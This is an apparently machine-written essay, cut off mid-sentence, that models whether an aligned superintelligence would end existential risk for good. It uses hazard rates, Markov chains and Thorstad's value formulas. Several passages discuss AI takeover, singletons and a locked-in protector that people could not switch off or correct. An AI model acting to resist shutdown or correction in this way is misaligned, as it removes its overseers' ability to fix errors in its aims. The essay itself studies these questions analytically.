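# Aligned superintelligence as an absorbing state of existential security

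## The time of perils and the idea that aligned AI would end it

The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, is high now but will drop to a much lower level if humanity survives a limited period of danger. Those who accept the hypothesis disagree about what would end that period. Some look to better institutions, others to economic growth or settlements beyond the Earth. Another view, which goes back to the early 2000s and is now common among people who work on AI risk, is that the period would end when someone builds a superintelligent AI with good aims, because it would deal with all the other threats and keep doing so indefinitely.

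The word "indefinitely" matters because helping humanity through the next century is worth far more if the danger then ends for good than if it only recedes for a while. If it ends for good, that help also helps to secure a future that may last billions of years. Modellers would call this permanent safety an absorbing state, meaning a state that a system never leaves once it has entered it.

### Catastrophe, hazard and survival

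In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when such an outcome happens. Bostrom's examples of disasters that don't qualify include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade, since humanity could recover from either. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts "unrecoverable dystopia" as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. An AI that kept humanity alive for ever in a terrible condition would therefore have caused an existential catastrophe, even if the world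 was safe from further shocks.

The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time (a year, unless stated otherwise), given that none has happened yet. The survival probability is the chance of reaching a given date without one, which is the product of the chances of getting through each year until then. With a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years, and practically no chance of surviving a million years.

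Estimates of the present hazard are much higher than that, though they rest more on judgement than on measurement. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford when the book came out, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year. If the same rate continued for ten centuries, humanity would have roughly a 16% chance of surviving them. So anyone who accepts an estimate like Ord's and expects a very long future has to believe that the hazard will fall a long way.

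### Growing up: Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a sequence that might occur on many planets, in which life emerges, intelligence evolves, and science then gives its inventors unprecedented power to save or take lives. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Sagan thought humanity was not prudent enough, having become powerful without becoming equally wise.

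In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to care so much about the outcome. He compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the second would be many times worse, mainly because it would prevent all later generations, whereas survivors of the first could in time rebuild. The extra 1% of deaths was not the main reason. His later writing also bears on a related idea, the "hinge of history", that the present is an unusually influential time.

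Ord's book combines these ideas. Ord calls the era of high risk that began with nuclear weapons the Precipice. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he compared it to walking along a narrow ledge and said he believed humanity would never face a more dangerous period. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is highest now and will later fall.

Ord calls the safer condition existential security. Michael Aird's *What is existential security* gathers the main passages, in which Ord describes "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, humanity has to preserve its potential by dealing with the immediate dangers, and protect it by setting up lasting safeguards. Ord adds that nobody should aim for a risk of exactly zero, because that is impossible and trying might even backfire. A low but constant risk is not enough either. At 1% per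 century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If instead the risk fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. Aird points out that a constant risk could also be enough if it were tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

In the passages on existential security, Ord expects humanity to reach this condition through major changes to norms and institutions, "prudence and patience", and greater resilience to disasters. He also suggests that the risk might keep falling without ever greater effort, because good institutions protect many centuries at once and humanity may eventually run out of new dangerous technologies to invent. He does not include AI among the means in these passages, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a claim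 that AI will deliver existential security. AI features prominently in the book as a danger. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives Ord's figures as about 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century, and about 3% each for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen human-made dangers.

### The machine that ends the danger

That claim has a different origin, mostly in Bostrom's work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific invention to sound judgement and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either. It achieves things no individual could,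 but it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

A superintelligence is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims its makers meant it to have. In an example of misalignment from Bostrom's 2002 paper, programmers ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This definition leaves open whose aims the system serves, so a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed a terrorist group would be aligned with that group but disastrous for everyone else. Bostrom's early papers used "friendliness" for something more demanding, a concern for humanity in general.

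Bostrom's 2002 paper listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, but it also recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help reduce other risks. His main worry was molecular nanotechnology. Self-replicating machines that could eat the biosphere looked easier to build than a defence against them, so attackers would have the advantage for some years. A superintelligence could shorten that period by speeding up research on defences, and it could also advise on policy. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

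A year later, Bostrom made stronger claims. He wrote that a superintelligence could help "reduce or eliminate" other existential risks, and that it might well be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to interfere with its main goal. A friendly superintelligence could also be relied on to stay friendly, or at least never to rid itself of its friendliness on purpose. He reasoned that an agent that wants X will refuse to turn itself into an agent that wants Y, because it will see that the change makes X less likely. Bostrom restricted this argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and said that it need not hold for human beings, whose motives are too tangled.

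Bostrom (2006), *What is a singleton?*, added the idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world government or a dominant AI, and it could be good, bad or neutral. A good one would solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the two ideas together. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading group's notes on the book, explains its notion of a "wise singleton", which is internally coordinated, without opponents, patient, and savvy about existential risks. Bostrom asks how capable such a singleton would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe, and the answer is that human intelligence would already be enough. If that is right, the safety in this picture comes less from intelligence than from having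 no opponents and keeping steady aims.

In 2023 Bernard described the AI version of the time of perils as a fairly common view among people focused on AI risk. On this view, misaligned AI is the main source of present danger, and aligned AI would remove both that danger and the others. Civilisation would then spread into space and become very hard to destroy. One proponent Bernard quotes thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives", partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. Bernard also found that earlier work had spent much more time on what would follow if the time of perils view were true than on whether it is true.

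### What Thorstad's critique leaves out

The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known critic of the hypothesis. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) was an early version of *High risk, low reward* (2023). His models show that high present risk does not by itself make reducing that risk more valuable, and often makes it less valuable, unless the risk soon falls to a very low level. He finds the reasons for expecting such a fall weak.

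Thorstad responds to the appeal to wisdom by asking how much any particular virtue could achieve, and takes perfect unity as an example. China and India each hold more than 15% of the world's population, so a single world actor would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now. Compared with a country that holds 5%, it would have twenty times as many, and so at most twenty times the reason to invest in safety. That is a large increase, but orders of magnitude smaller than the drop in risk that the hypothesis requires. Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people value extra consumption less and survival more as they grow richer, so they move labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. One objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry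 people most come from new technology. Another is that the result assumes the best possible use of resources, whereas each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to the others.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the further argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilisation under "a single entity capable of managing existential risks", citing Bostrom's 2014 book. Thorstad explains that the answer depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are hard to settle within one paper. In an online discussion of the 2022 version, Thorstad had said much the same, adding that such a debate would have little to do with the models, and that the case for reducing existential risk might turn out to depend largely on beliefs about AI.

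The most careful attack on the time of perils does not apply to the version that many of its defenders hold, and some of its individual objections do not carry over either. The limits on unity and patience concern human voters and governments, and free-riding among countries disappears if there is only one power. Another of Thorstad's points carries over better. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also send one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks the second use is the greater danger. A superintelligence that protected humanity with powerful new tools would face the same problem, and would have to keep those tools out of the wrong hands for as long as they existed.

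### The assumption as an argument

Bernard breaks the AI version into eighteen premises, ranging from how hard alignment is to whether future lives will be worth living. Five of them concern the fall in risk itself. One of the five, that bad actors never control the AI, is partly about whose aims the AI serves and partly about rival powers, so the core of the reasoning fits into four premises. These four assume that the transition to superintelligence has gone well, meaning that the system is aligned and its aims are good for humanity as a whole.

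1. Aligned superintelligence can remove the known existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, or reduce them to almost nothing.
2. It can hold rival AI systems and rival powers in check, including people who would use AI of their own to do harm.
3. It stays aligned, through every later version of itself and every attempt to corrupt it.
4. No new or unknown danger takes the place of the old ones.

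Therefore, the hazard rate falls to near zero after the transition and stays there.

The argument can't be used to estimate how likely a good transition is. That likelihood depends on other quantities, including the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that a catastrophe follows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses these two to estimate the risk from superintelligence this century.

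The premises are not independent. As Bernard notes, if AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks, it is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. But all of the premises must hold, because each rules out a different source of catastrophe. If the separate hazards are small, the yearly hazard that remains after a successful transition, ε, is at most roughly the sum of four parts: what is left of the known risks, the risk from rivals, the risk that the system's aims change, and whatever nobody has thought of. If the chance of a catastrophic change in the system's aims were 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first thousand years, even if the other three hazards were zero.

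## What makes a state absorbing, and what only makes it long-lasting

A Markov chain models something that moves between a set of states, with a known chance of each move. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with a hospital patient who is healthy, sick or dead. Healthy patients can fall sick, sick ones can recover, and both can die, but nobody comes back from death, so death is an absorbing state. To complete the model, one assigns a number to each possible move, such as the chance that a healthy patient falls sick within a week. In the simplest version, these numbers depend only on the patient's present state, not on how long the patient has been sick. This restriction is the Markov property.

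Everyone agrees that the hospital model should have no arrow leading out of death, but people dispute whether models of AI and existential risk should have one leading out of the secure state.

### A chain with three states

The smallest chain that can represent the argument has three states. In "perils", humanity has no superintelligence and faces the present dangers. In "secure", there is an aligned superintelligence with good aims for humanity as a whole. In "lost", an existential catastrophe has happened.

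Superintelligence arrives with a yearly chance α, and its arrival goes well with chance q. Before it arrives, other catastrophes strike with a yearly chance δ. After a successful transition, the yearly hazard is ε, as before. If we ignore the tiny chance that two of these events happen in the same year, the yearly probability of each move is as follows.

| From | To perils | To secure | To lost |
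|---|---|---|---|
| Perils | 1 − α − δ | qα | (1 − q)α + δ |
| Secure | 0 | 1 − ε | ε |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that humanity, starting in perils, ever reaches security. It gets there this year with probability qα. With probability 1 − α − δ it is still in perils next year, and then its chance is p again, because the chain has no memory. So p = qα + (1 − α − δ)p, which gives

p = qα / (α + δ).

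The fraction α/(α + δ) is the chance that superintelligence arrives before some other catastrophe does, and q is the chance that it then turns out well.

Suppose α = 1% a year, δ = 0.1% a year and q = 0.8. (This δ is slightly more than Ord's figures imply for everything except AI.) The chance of reaching security is then 0.008/0.011, or 0.727. The chance of a bad transition is 0.182, and the chance of another catastrophe happening first is 0.091. Many people expect superintelligence much sooner than an α of 1% suggests. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists forecasts between 2027 and 2047 for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans. Raising α to 5% a year lifts the chance of reaching security only to 0.784, because that chance can never exceed q.

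*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of control over AI, distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model, from "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. In the chain, 1 − q is a step hazard, which humanity faces once, while δ and ε are state hazards, which add up for as long as humanity remains in the state. The formula for p does not contain ε, so a high chance of reaching the secure state is no evidence that the state will last.

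### Zero, small or falling

Someone who calls the secure state permanent might mean that ε is exactly zero, that it is very small, or that it keeps falling. These claims have very different consequences.

Growiec and Prettner take ε to be exactly zero. In their model an AI takes over the world's main decisions, and if it is aligned and "corrigible", the extinction hazard is zero and humanity survives with probability 1. A corrigible AI, in their sense, corrects its picture of human welfare as it learns and keeps its aims stable as it improves itself. An AI that is aligned at first but not corrigible eventually leads to doom, but they treat this as a one-off probability, which in the three-state chain would lower q and leave ε at zero. If half of all such AIs were aligned and half of those were corrigible, q would be 0.25, and humanity would be completely safe in that quarter of cases. The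 zero comes from their definition of success, so it isn't evidence that success would be permanent.

If a small, constant annual hazard ε remains, humanity is certain to be lost eventually. Growiec and Prettner say so in a footnote, where they add a constant background hazard from sources other than AI. Thorstad's version of the time of perils in *High risk, low reward* also has risk fall to a low constant level. The secure period then has a mean length of 1/ε and a median of about 0.69/ε. A hazard of 1 in a million a year gives a million years on average, several times as long as our species has existed but short compared with the billions of years that some longtermists hope for.

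A hazard that keeps falling can behave like either of the other two, depending on how fast it falls. The table gives the chance that humanity is in the secure state at various dates, assuming it is in the perils state now and using the same α, δ and q as above.

| Hazard after the transition | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
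| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 73% | 72% | 66% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 66% | 27% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 at first, then falling by 1% a year | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The last two rows start with the same hazard, but in the last row all the yearly hazards add up to only 0.01, so a secure period has about a 99% chance of never ending.

Permanent survival has a positive probability only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite number. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving n years is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). Since 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), this product is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)), so the chance of survival goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. The converse also holds, as long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe. If the sum is finite, the hazards eventually fall below one half.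 From then on, 1 − h is at least e^(−2h), which keeps the product above zero.

A hazard that approaches zero leaves a chance of lasting for ever only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard in year n is 1/(n+1)², it is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of surviving n years is then (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which falls from 3/4 to 2/3 to 5/8 and levels off at one half. If the hazard is instead 1/(n+1), the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n+1), which is 1% after 99 years, one in a million after 999,999 years, and zero in the limit. Loss is therefore certain, yet the expected length of survival is infinite, because it is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Growiec and Prettner note the same combination in continuous time.

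In continuous time, the sum becomes the area under the hazard curve, called the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

The secure state doesn't have to last forever, so ε doesn't have to be zero, and Aird's point that a tiny constant risk can be enough applies here too. Treating the state as absorbing is a fair approximation if the cumulative hazard over the future that matters is far below 1. For a future of a billion years, a constant ε would have to be far below 1 in a billion per year. Defending the assumption therefore requires arguing either that ε is extraordinarily small or that the hazard will keep falling.

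### A falling hazard without AI

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) offers one such reason, in the growth model to which Thorstad responds. The modelled economy produces consumption goods and safety goods, which include anything that reduces the risk of catastrophe, from arms treaties to laboratory containment. The hazard is proportional to Cᵃ/Hᵇ, where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. If society devotes fixed shares of its workers and scientists to each, both outputs grow at the same rate, and the result depends on which exponent is larger. If b is larger, the hazard falls exponentially, its sum over all time is finite, and humanity may survive for good. If the exponents are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. If a is larger, the hazard rises without limit. Fixed shares are only a benchmark,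 because people shift resources towards safety as they get richer. If a is only moderately larger than b, this shift can make the hazard rise at first and then fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a reworked version of the paper, find that the path of the hazard depends on γ, with a threshold at 1. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is above 1, a planner who balances consumption against safety will eventually cut the hazard exponentially, and the chance of long-run survival is positive. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t and catastrophe is certain, as in the 1/(n+1) example. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant.

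The simulation uses γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks some 25 years from now and in the long run shrinks by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, as much as humanity would face in 430 years at today's rate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these settings to make the curve easy to read, so the 65% is not a forecast. The planner is also a large assumption. A commenter in a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that this fear need not fade however rich they become. Still, the model shows that lasting survival is possible without an absorbing secure state. Its economy never reaches a date after which the danger is over,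 but it gets safer fast enough for the total risk to stay finite. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting safety could similarly claim that ε starts small and shrinks as the system learns, without claiming that it is ever zero.

### What other models treat as final

In a chain with a finite number of states and constant probabilities, if an absorbing state can be reached from every state, the system will eventually enter one. A modeller who makes catastrophes the only absorbing states in such a chain therefore makes catastrophe certain, whatever probabilities they choose.

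*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* turns Ord's estimates for eleven risks into rates and gives each catastrophe its own absorbing state. The only other state is the present one. The model yields a total risk of about 18% over a century, close to Ord's one in six, and a mean time to catastrophe of 194 years. That mean depends heavily on the assumption, offered only as a demonstration, that the risk from AI doubles every five years for a century and then stays level. If the same 18% per century were spread evenly, the mean would be about 510 years. To represent an AI transition, the model would need a second non-catastrophic state that has much lower rates and can be reached from the present one. The paper does suggest adding "elevated states", such as a world with 3°C of warming, in which other risks are higher. A secure state could be added in the same way, but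 with lower risks.

A different chain, which a writer called Arepo presents in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, has absorbing states at both ends. Its purpose is to work out how much a collapse short of extinction would damage humanity's long-run prospects. Civilisation can fall back from the time of perils to an industrial, preindustrial or bare-survival state, climb up again, and become multiplanetary. It ends either in extinction or in an "interstellar" state with self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, which Arepo equates with existential security. Arepo gives four reasons:

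- It keeps the model simple.
- Most conceivable threats could not destroy every settlement, and the survivors could resettle the places that were lost.
- Any technology able to destroy an interstellar civilisation would probably have done so already, in the hundreds or thousands of years it took to get that far.
- Either the universe contains background threats that could wipe out such a civilisation, or it doesn't. Nearly all the expected value lies in the case where it doesn't, so a model meant for decisions can concentrate on that case.

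The point about surviving settlements holds for local disasters. It is weaker for AI, because colonies that rely on copies of the same system could all fail for the same reason, and Arepo lists a hostile AI among the things that might still destroy an interstellar civilisation. The argument from past survival rules out only large hazards. A civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years at an annual hazard of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance at 1 in 10,000, so surviving that long is hardly any evidence for a hazard of zero over one of 1 in 10,000. The argument about expected value is a reason to act as if the state were absorbing, but it is not evidence that the state is absorbing.

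Arepo acknowledges that the chain represents AI only crudely, partly because the idea that AI resolves everything is still under discussion. Misaligned AI is included as one of the ways to go extinct. The first version left out aligned AI, but Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, widened the interstellar state to include a civilisation that "gains existential security in some other way". That state can now include aligned superintelligence, but the argument for treating it as absorbing was based on the distance between stars. It would be fairer to give aligned superintelligence its own state, with its own ε.

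The physicist and mathematician Jobst Heitzig has worked on a closely related problem in climate research. His 2016 paper with Kittel and colleagues, *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, pictures humanity in a boat on a system of rivers and pools, some parts sunny and others dark. Rowing stands for deliberate management. In a "shelter" the boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows. In a "lake" the crew can either keep rowing to stay in the sun or go through a dark stretch to reach a shelter. In a "backwater" they must also keep rowing to stay in the sun, but they cannot reach a shelter. A "trench" is dark for ever, and nobody can escape from it. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the choice in a lake as one between eventual safety and uninterrupted desirability.

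Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018) turn the picture into a four-state model in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*. Each generation in the lake can carry on as before, which leaves the next generation in either the lake or the trench, or it can choose a passage that brings one generation of suffering and then a shelter for ever. Trench and shelter are both absorbing, and the probability of staying in the lake for ever is zero. In a comment on Arepo's post, Heitzig identifies the interstellar state with a shelter and guesses that humanity is now in a lake, or in a place from which it could row to a shelter without going through the dark. The passage always succeeds in this model, so the main change needed for an AI transition would be to make it lead to the trench with probability 1 − q.

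The boat also raises the harder question of whether a world protected by a superintelligence is a shelter. The people in it can stop rowing, but the AI has to keep watching for rivals and engineered diseases, and repairing itself, for as long as the danger exists. Heitzig and Kittel's own example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail and can never stop. Most of the dispute about the absorbing state is over whether the AI counts as part of the river or as a rower. The secure state is a shelter if the AI is part of the river and as dependable as a current. If the AI is a rower, the state lasts only as long as it keeps rowing, and ε is the chance that it fails.

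### Safe, fixed and good

A state can be absorbing without being good. An unbreakable tyranny, such as Ord's "world in chains", described in *AI acceleration*, might be very good at preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but it belongs in "lost". Measuring security by the chance of extinction alone would misclassify it. Aschenbrenner avoids the problem by excluding creeping authoritarianism from the 2019 model, and Arepo notes that a full treatment would split the interstellar state into one of astronomical value and one of astronomical disvalue.

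Splitting "lost" into separate states can help too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and meaningful human agency, and lists irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction as different endpoints. Of these, only extinction is obviously absorbing. A tyranny with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year will last a thousand years on average but eventually end. Whether that horror is an existential catastrophe depends on what people can still achieve afterwards. People living at the time might be unable to tell it from a tyranny that will never fall.

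A safe but stagnant world is harder to classify. If humanity lives comfortably on one planet for ever and never does anything more, Bostrom's definition counts this as a catastrophe, provided that the loss of potential is drastic enough. Arepo treats stagnation as one way of failing to become interstellar, not as a separate state. But a stagnant world may not be safe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society would stop changing if technology did. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, if technology stops at a level that carries any hazard, that hazard continues for ever and catastrophe is certain, though a low enough hazard could delay it for a very long time. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) faults earlier studies for treating stagnation as perfectly safe when some risky technology may already exist. A superintelligence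 might halt technology and also remove the remaining hazards. The world would then be secure, but whether it was also good would depend on what people had given up.

People may also choose to leave a secure state. Suppose that ε is zero, but that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people decide to dismantle the superintelligence and return to perils. From there they have a 0.727 chance of reaching security again, if α, δ and q are unchanged. On average, humanity will have 2.67 secure periods of 10,000 years each, about 27,000 years in all, but its eventual loss is certain even though no catastrophe ever happens in the secure state. The prospect improves if people learn from each attempt, but the finite-sum condition then applies to the chances of failure on successive returns.

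The obvious remedy is to forbid people to leave, which is a form of lock-in, though it need not freeze everything. Mathematicians call a set of states closed if the system can move around inside the set but never leave it. Heitzig's shelter, for example, is a whole region in which the boat can drift. Similarly, "secure" could cover a vast number of different societies, with changing laws, populations and ideals, as long as none of them leads back to danger. This kind of security allows a great deal of freedom, but it always locks in at least its own continuation, so people could not switch off their protector even if they wanted to. If the protector's aims contained a mistake, the same barrier might keep people from correcting it.

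### Why age matters

With a constant ε, a superintelligence that has guarded humanity for a million years is exactly as likely to fail next year as one that began yesterday. This is the Markov property, and it is hard to believe of institutions. Old institutions may be more reliable because the fragile ones failed early. They may also decay as rules pile up, officials forget what the safeguards were for, and small faults go unrepaired. The hospital model has the same weakness, since patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die than those who have just fallen ill. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* acknowledges this flaw, but its author could not think of an existential risk for which memory matters much.

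A system that has to last for ever is a good candidate for ageing, meaning that its hazard rises the longer it runs. Growiec and Prettner describe an aligned AI whose side effects are negligible at first but build up until they are lethal, such as pollutants whose danger becomes apparent only with time, or the psychological strain of living in an increasingly alien world. Even slow ageing greatly shortens the secure period. If ε, the annual chance that security ends, stays at 1 in a million, the median secure period is about 690,000 years. If it starts at 1 in a million and grows by 1% a year, the median is about 890 years.

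Modellers can repair the chain by making age part of the state, so that "secure for one year" leads to "secure for two years" and so on, each with its own hazard. Arepo similarly numbers civilisations by how many collapses they have been through. No single secure state is then absorbing, because each lasts only a year. Whether humanity can stay within this series of states for ever depends on the sum of their hazards, and a system that ages cannot stay secure for ever unless something renews it faster than it wears out.

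## How the value of reducing risk depends on the hazard after the transition

The value of reducing risk today depends strongly on how long any later period of safety lasts. The formulas below show this, starting with the case in which no safer period ever comes.

### A risk that never changes

Ord devised the simplest model, and Thorstad presents it in *High risk, low reward*. In this model every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity gains the value of a century only by surviving it. The first century therefore contributes v(1 − r) in expectation, the second v(1 − r)², and so on. Adding up this geometric series gives the value of the world today:

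V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, which Thorstad takes as the pessimist's figure, the whole future is worth only 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the century itself and everything after it, which is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The cut is therefore worth

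fr × v/r = fv.

Because the risk cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilisation whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it altogether is worth one century. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) explains why, drawing on unpublished work by Ord. If the risk is high, there is a lot of it to remove but not much future to save. If the risk is low, the future is long, but even a large fractional cut barely changes the chance of reaching it. Ord adds that reducing risk is no more valuable at levels in between.

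Thorstad shows that measuring cuts in percentage points rather than as fractions weakens the pessimist's case for reducing risk even further. An absolute cut of size f is worth fv/r, so removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. Sittler prefers fractions because the last few percentage points of a risk are usually the hardest to remove.

Longer-lasting interventions also help less than one might expect. Cutting the risk to zero for the next N centuries is worth N centuries of value. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only 0.56v, and permanently cutting it by 90% is worth 45v. In general, permanently cutting the risk r by a fraction f is worth (f/(1 − f)) × v/r, which grows without limit as f approaches 1. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that eliminating all risk for all time would have infinite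 value in this model, but says he knows of no proposed intervention that could do it. An aligned superintelligence that made the world permanently safe would be such an intervention, so this footnote concerns the same possibility as the one that sets the AI argument aside.

### A peril that ends on a fixed date

Thorstad's model of the time of perils adds a safer period. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level r_l for good. A world that has already reached the safer period is worth

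V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l,

which is the first formula with the later risk in place of the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

Both terms contain the factor fr, the increase in the chance of surviving this century. The first term multiplies it by v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r, the expected value of the perilous centuries, including the present one, given survival through this century. This product can never be more than fv, so it is always small.

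The second term is the value of the gain after the perilous period. To reach safety, humanity must also survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and it then has a future worth V_SAFE. Thorstad calls this term the "crucial factor" because it is the only one that can become very large.

With r = 20%, f = 10%, a peril of two centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, the first term is 0.036v. In the second, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. An 80% chance of surviving the next one turns them into 1.6 points, and V_SAFE is 999v, so the second term is about 16v. Thorstad gives the total for a range of cases, all with r = 20% and f = 10%:

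| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the text of both versions of the paper, Thorstad pairs the 160 centuries with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the table give 16.)

Thorstad draws two conditions from these results. The peril must be short, because the chance of surviving it shrinks exponentially with its length. The later risk must also be very low, because V_SAFE is roughly v divided by that risk. He illustrates the first condition by comparing someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on each day of a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily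 on improving it, while the second has practically no chance and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The two conditions can compensate for each other. The last column of the table shows little value because its later risks are only moderately low. With fifty centuries of peril and a later risk of one in a billion per century, the same 10% cut would be worth about 360v. If the later risk were exactly zero, the cut would have infinite value however long the peril lasted, so assuming an absorbing state makes the first condition unnecessary.

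The formula also limits Thorstad's claim that pessimism about present risk weakens the case for reducing it. For a given later risk, the second term is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is largest when r = 1/N. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, raising the risk above 2% per century lowers the value of a fractional cut, but if it lasts only two centuries, the second term keeps growing until the risk reaches 50% per century. People who expect superintelligence soon usually assume a short peril, so for them a higher present risk makes reducing it more valuable.

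These figures are risks per century, while the three-state chain uses yearly hazards. A yearly hazard h gives a risk of 1 − (1 − h)^100 per century. A risk of 20% per century is therefore about 0.22% a year, and later risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century are very close to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million a year.

### A peril that ends with an event

In Thorstad's model, the danger ends at a fixed time, and humanity only has to survive until then. Sittler has a version in which an event permanently lowers the risk, but that event also happens on a fixed date and always succeeds. In one example, the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century after that, and halving this century's risk adds nearly 20 centuries to civilisation's expected length. If the risk stayed at 10%, halving this century's risk would add half a century.

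The arrival of superintelligence differs from this because nobody knows its date and because it can itself be the catastrophe. The three-state chain allows for both differences. If, as before, superintelligence arrives with a yearly chance α of 1% and goes well with a chance q of 0.8, and other catastrophes strike with a yearly chance of 0.1%, the chance p of ever reaching security is 0.727.

Since a secure period lasts 1/ε years on average, the future, measured in years of civilisation at its present value, is worth about

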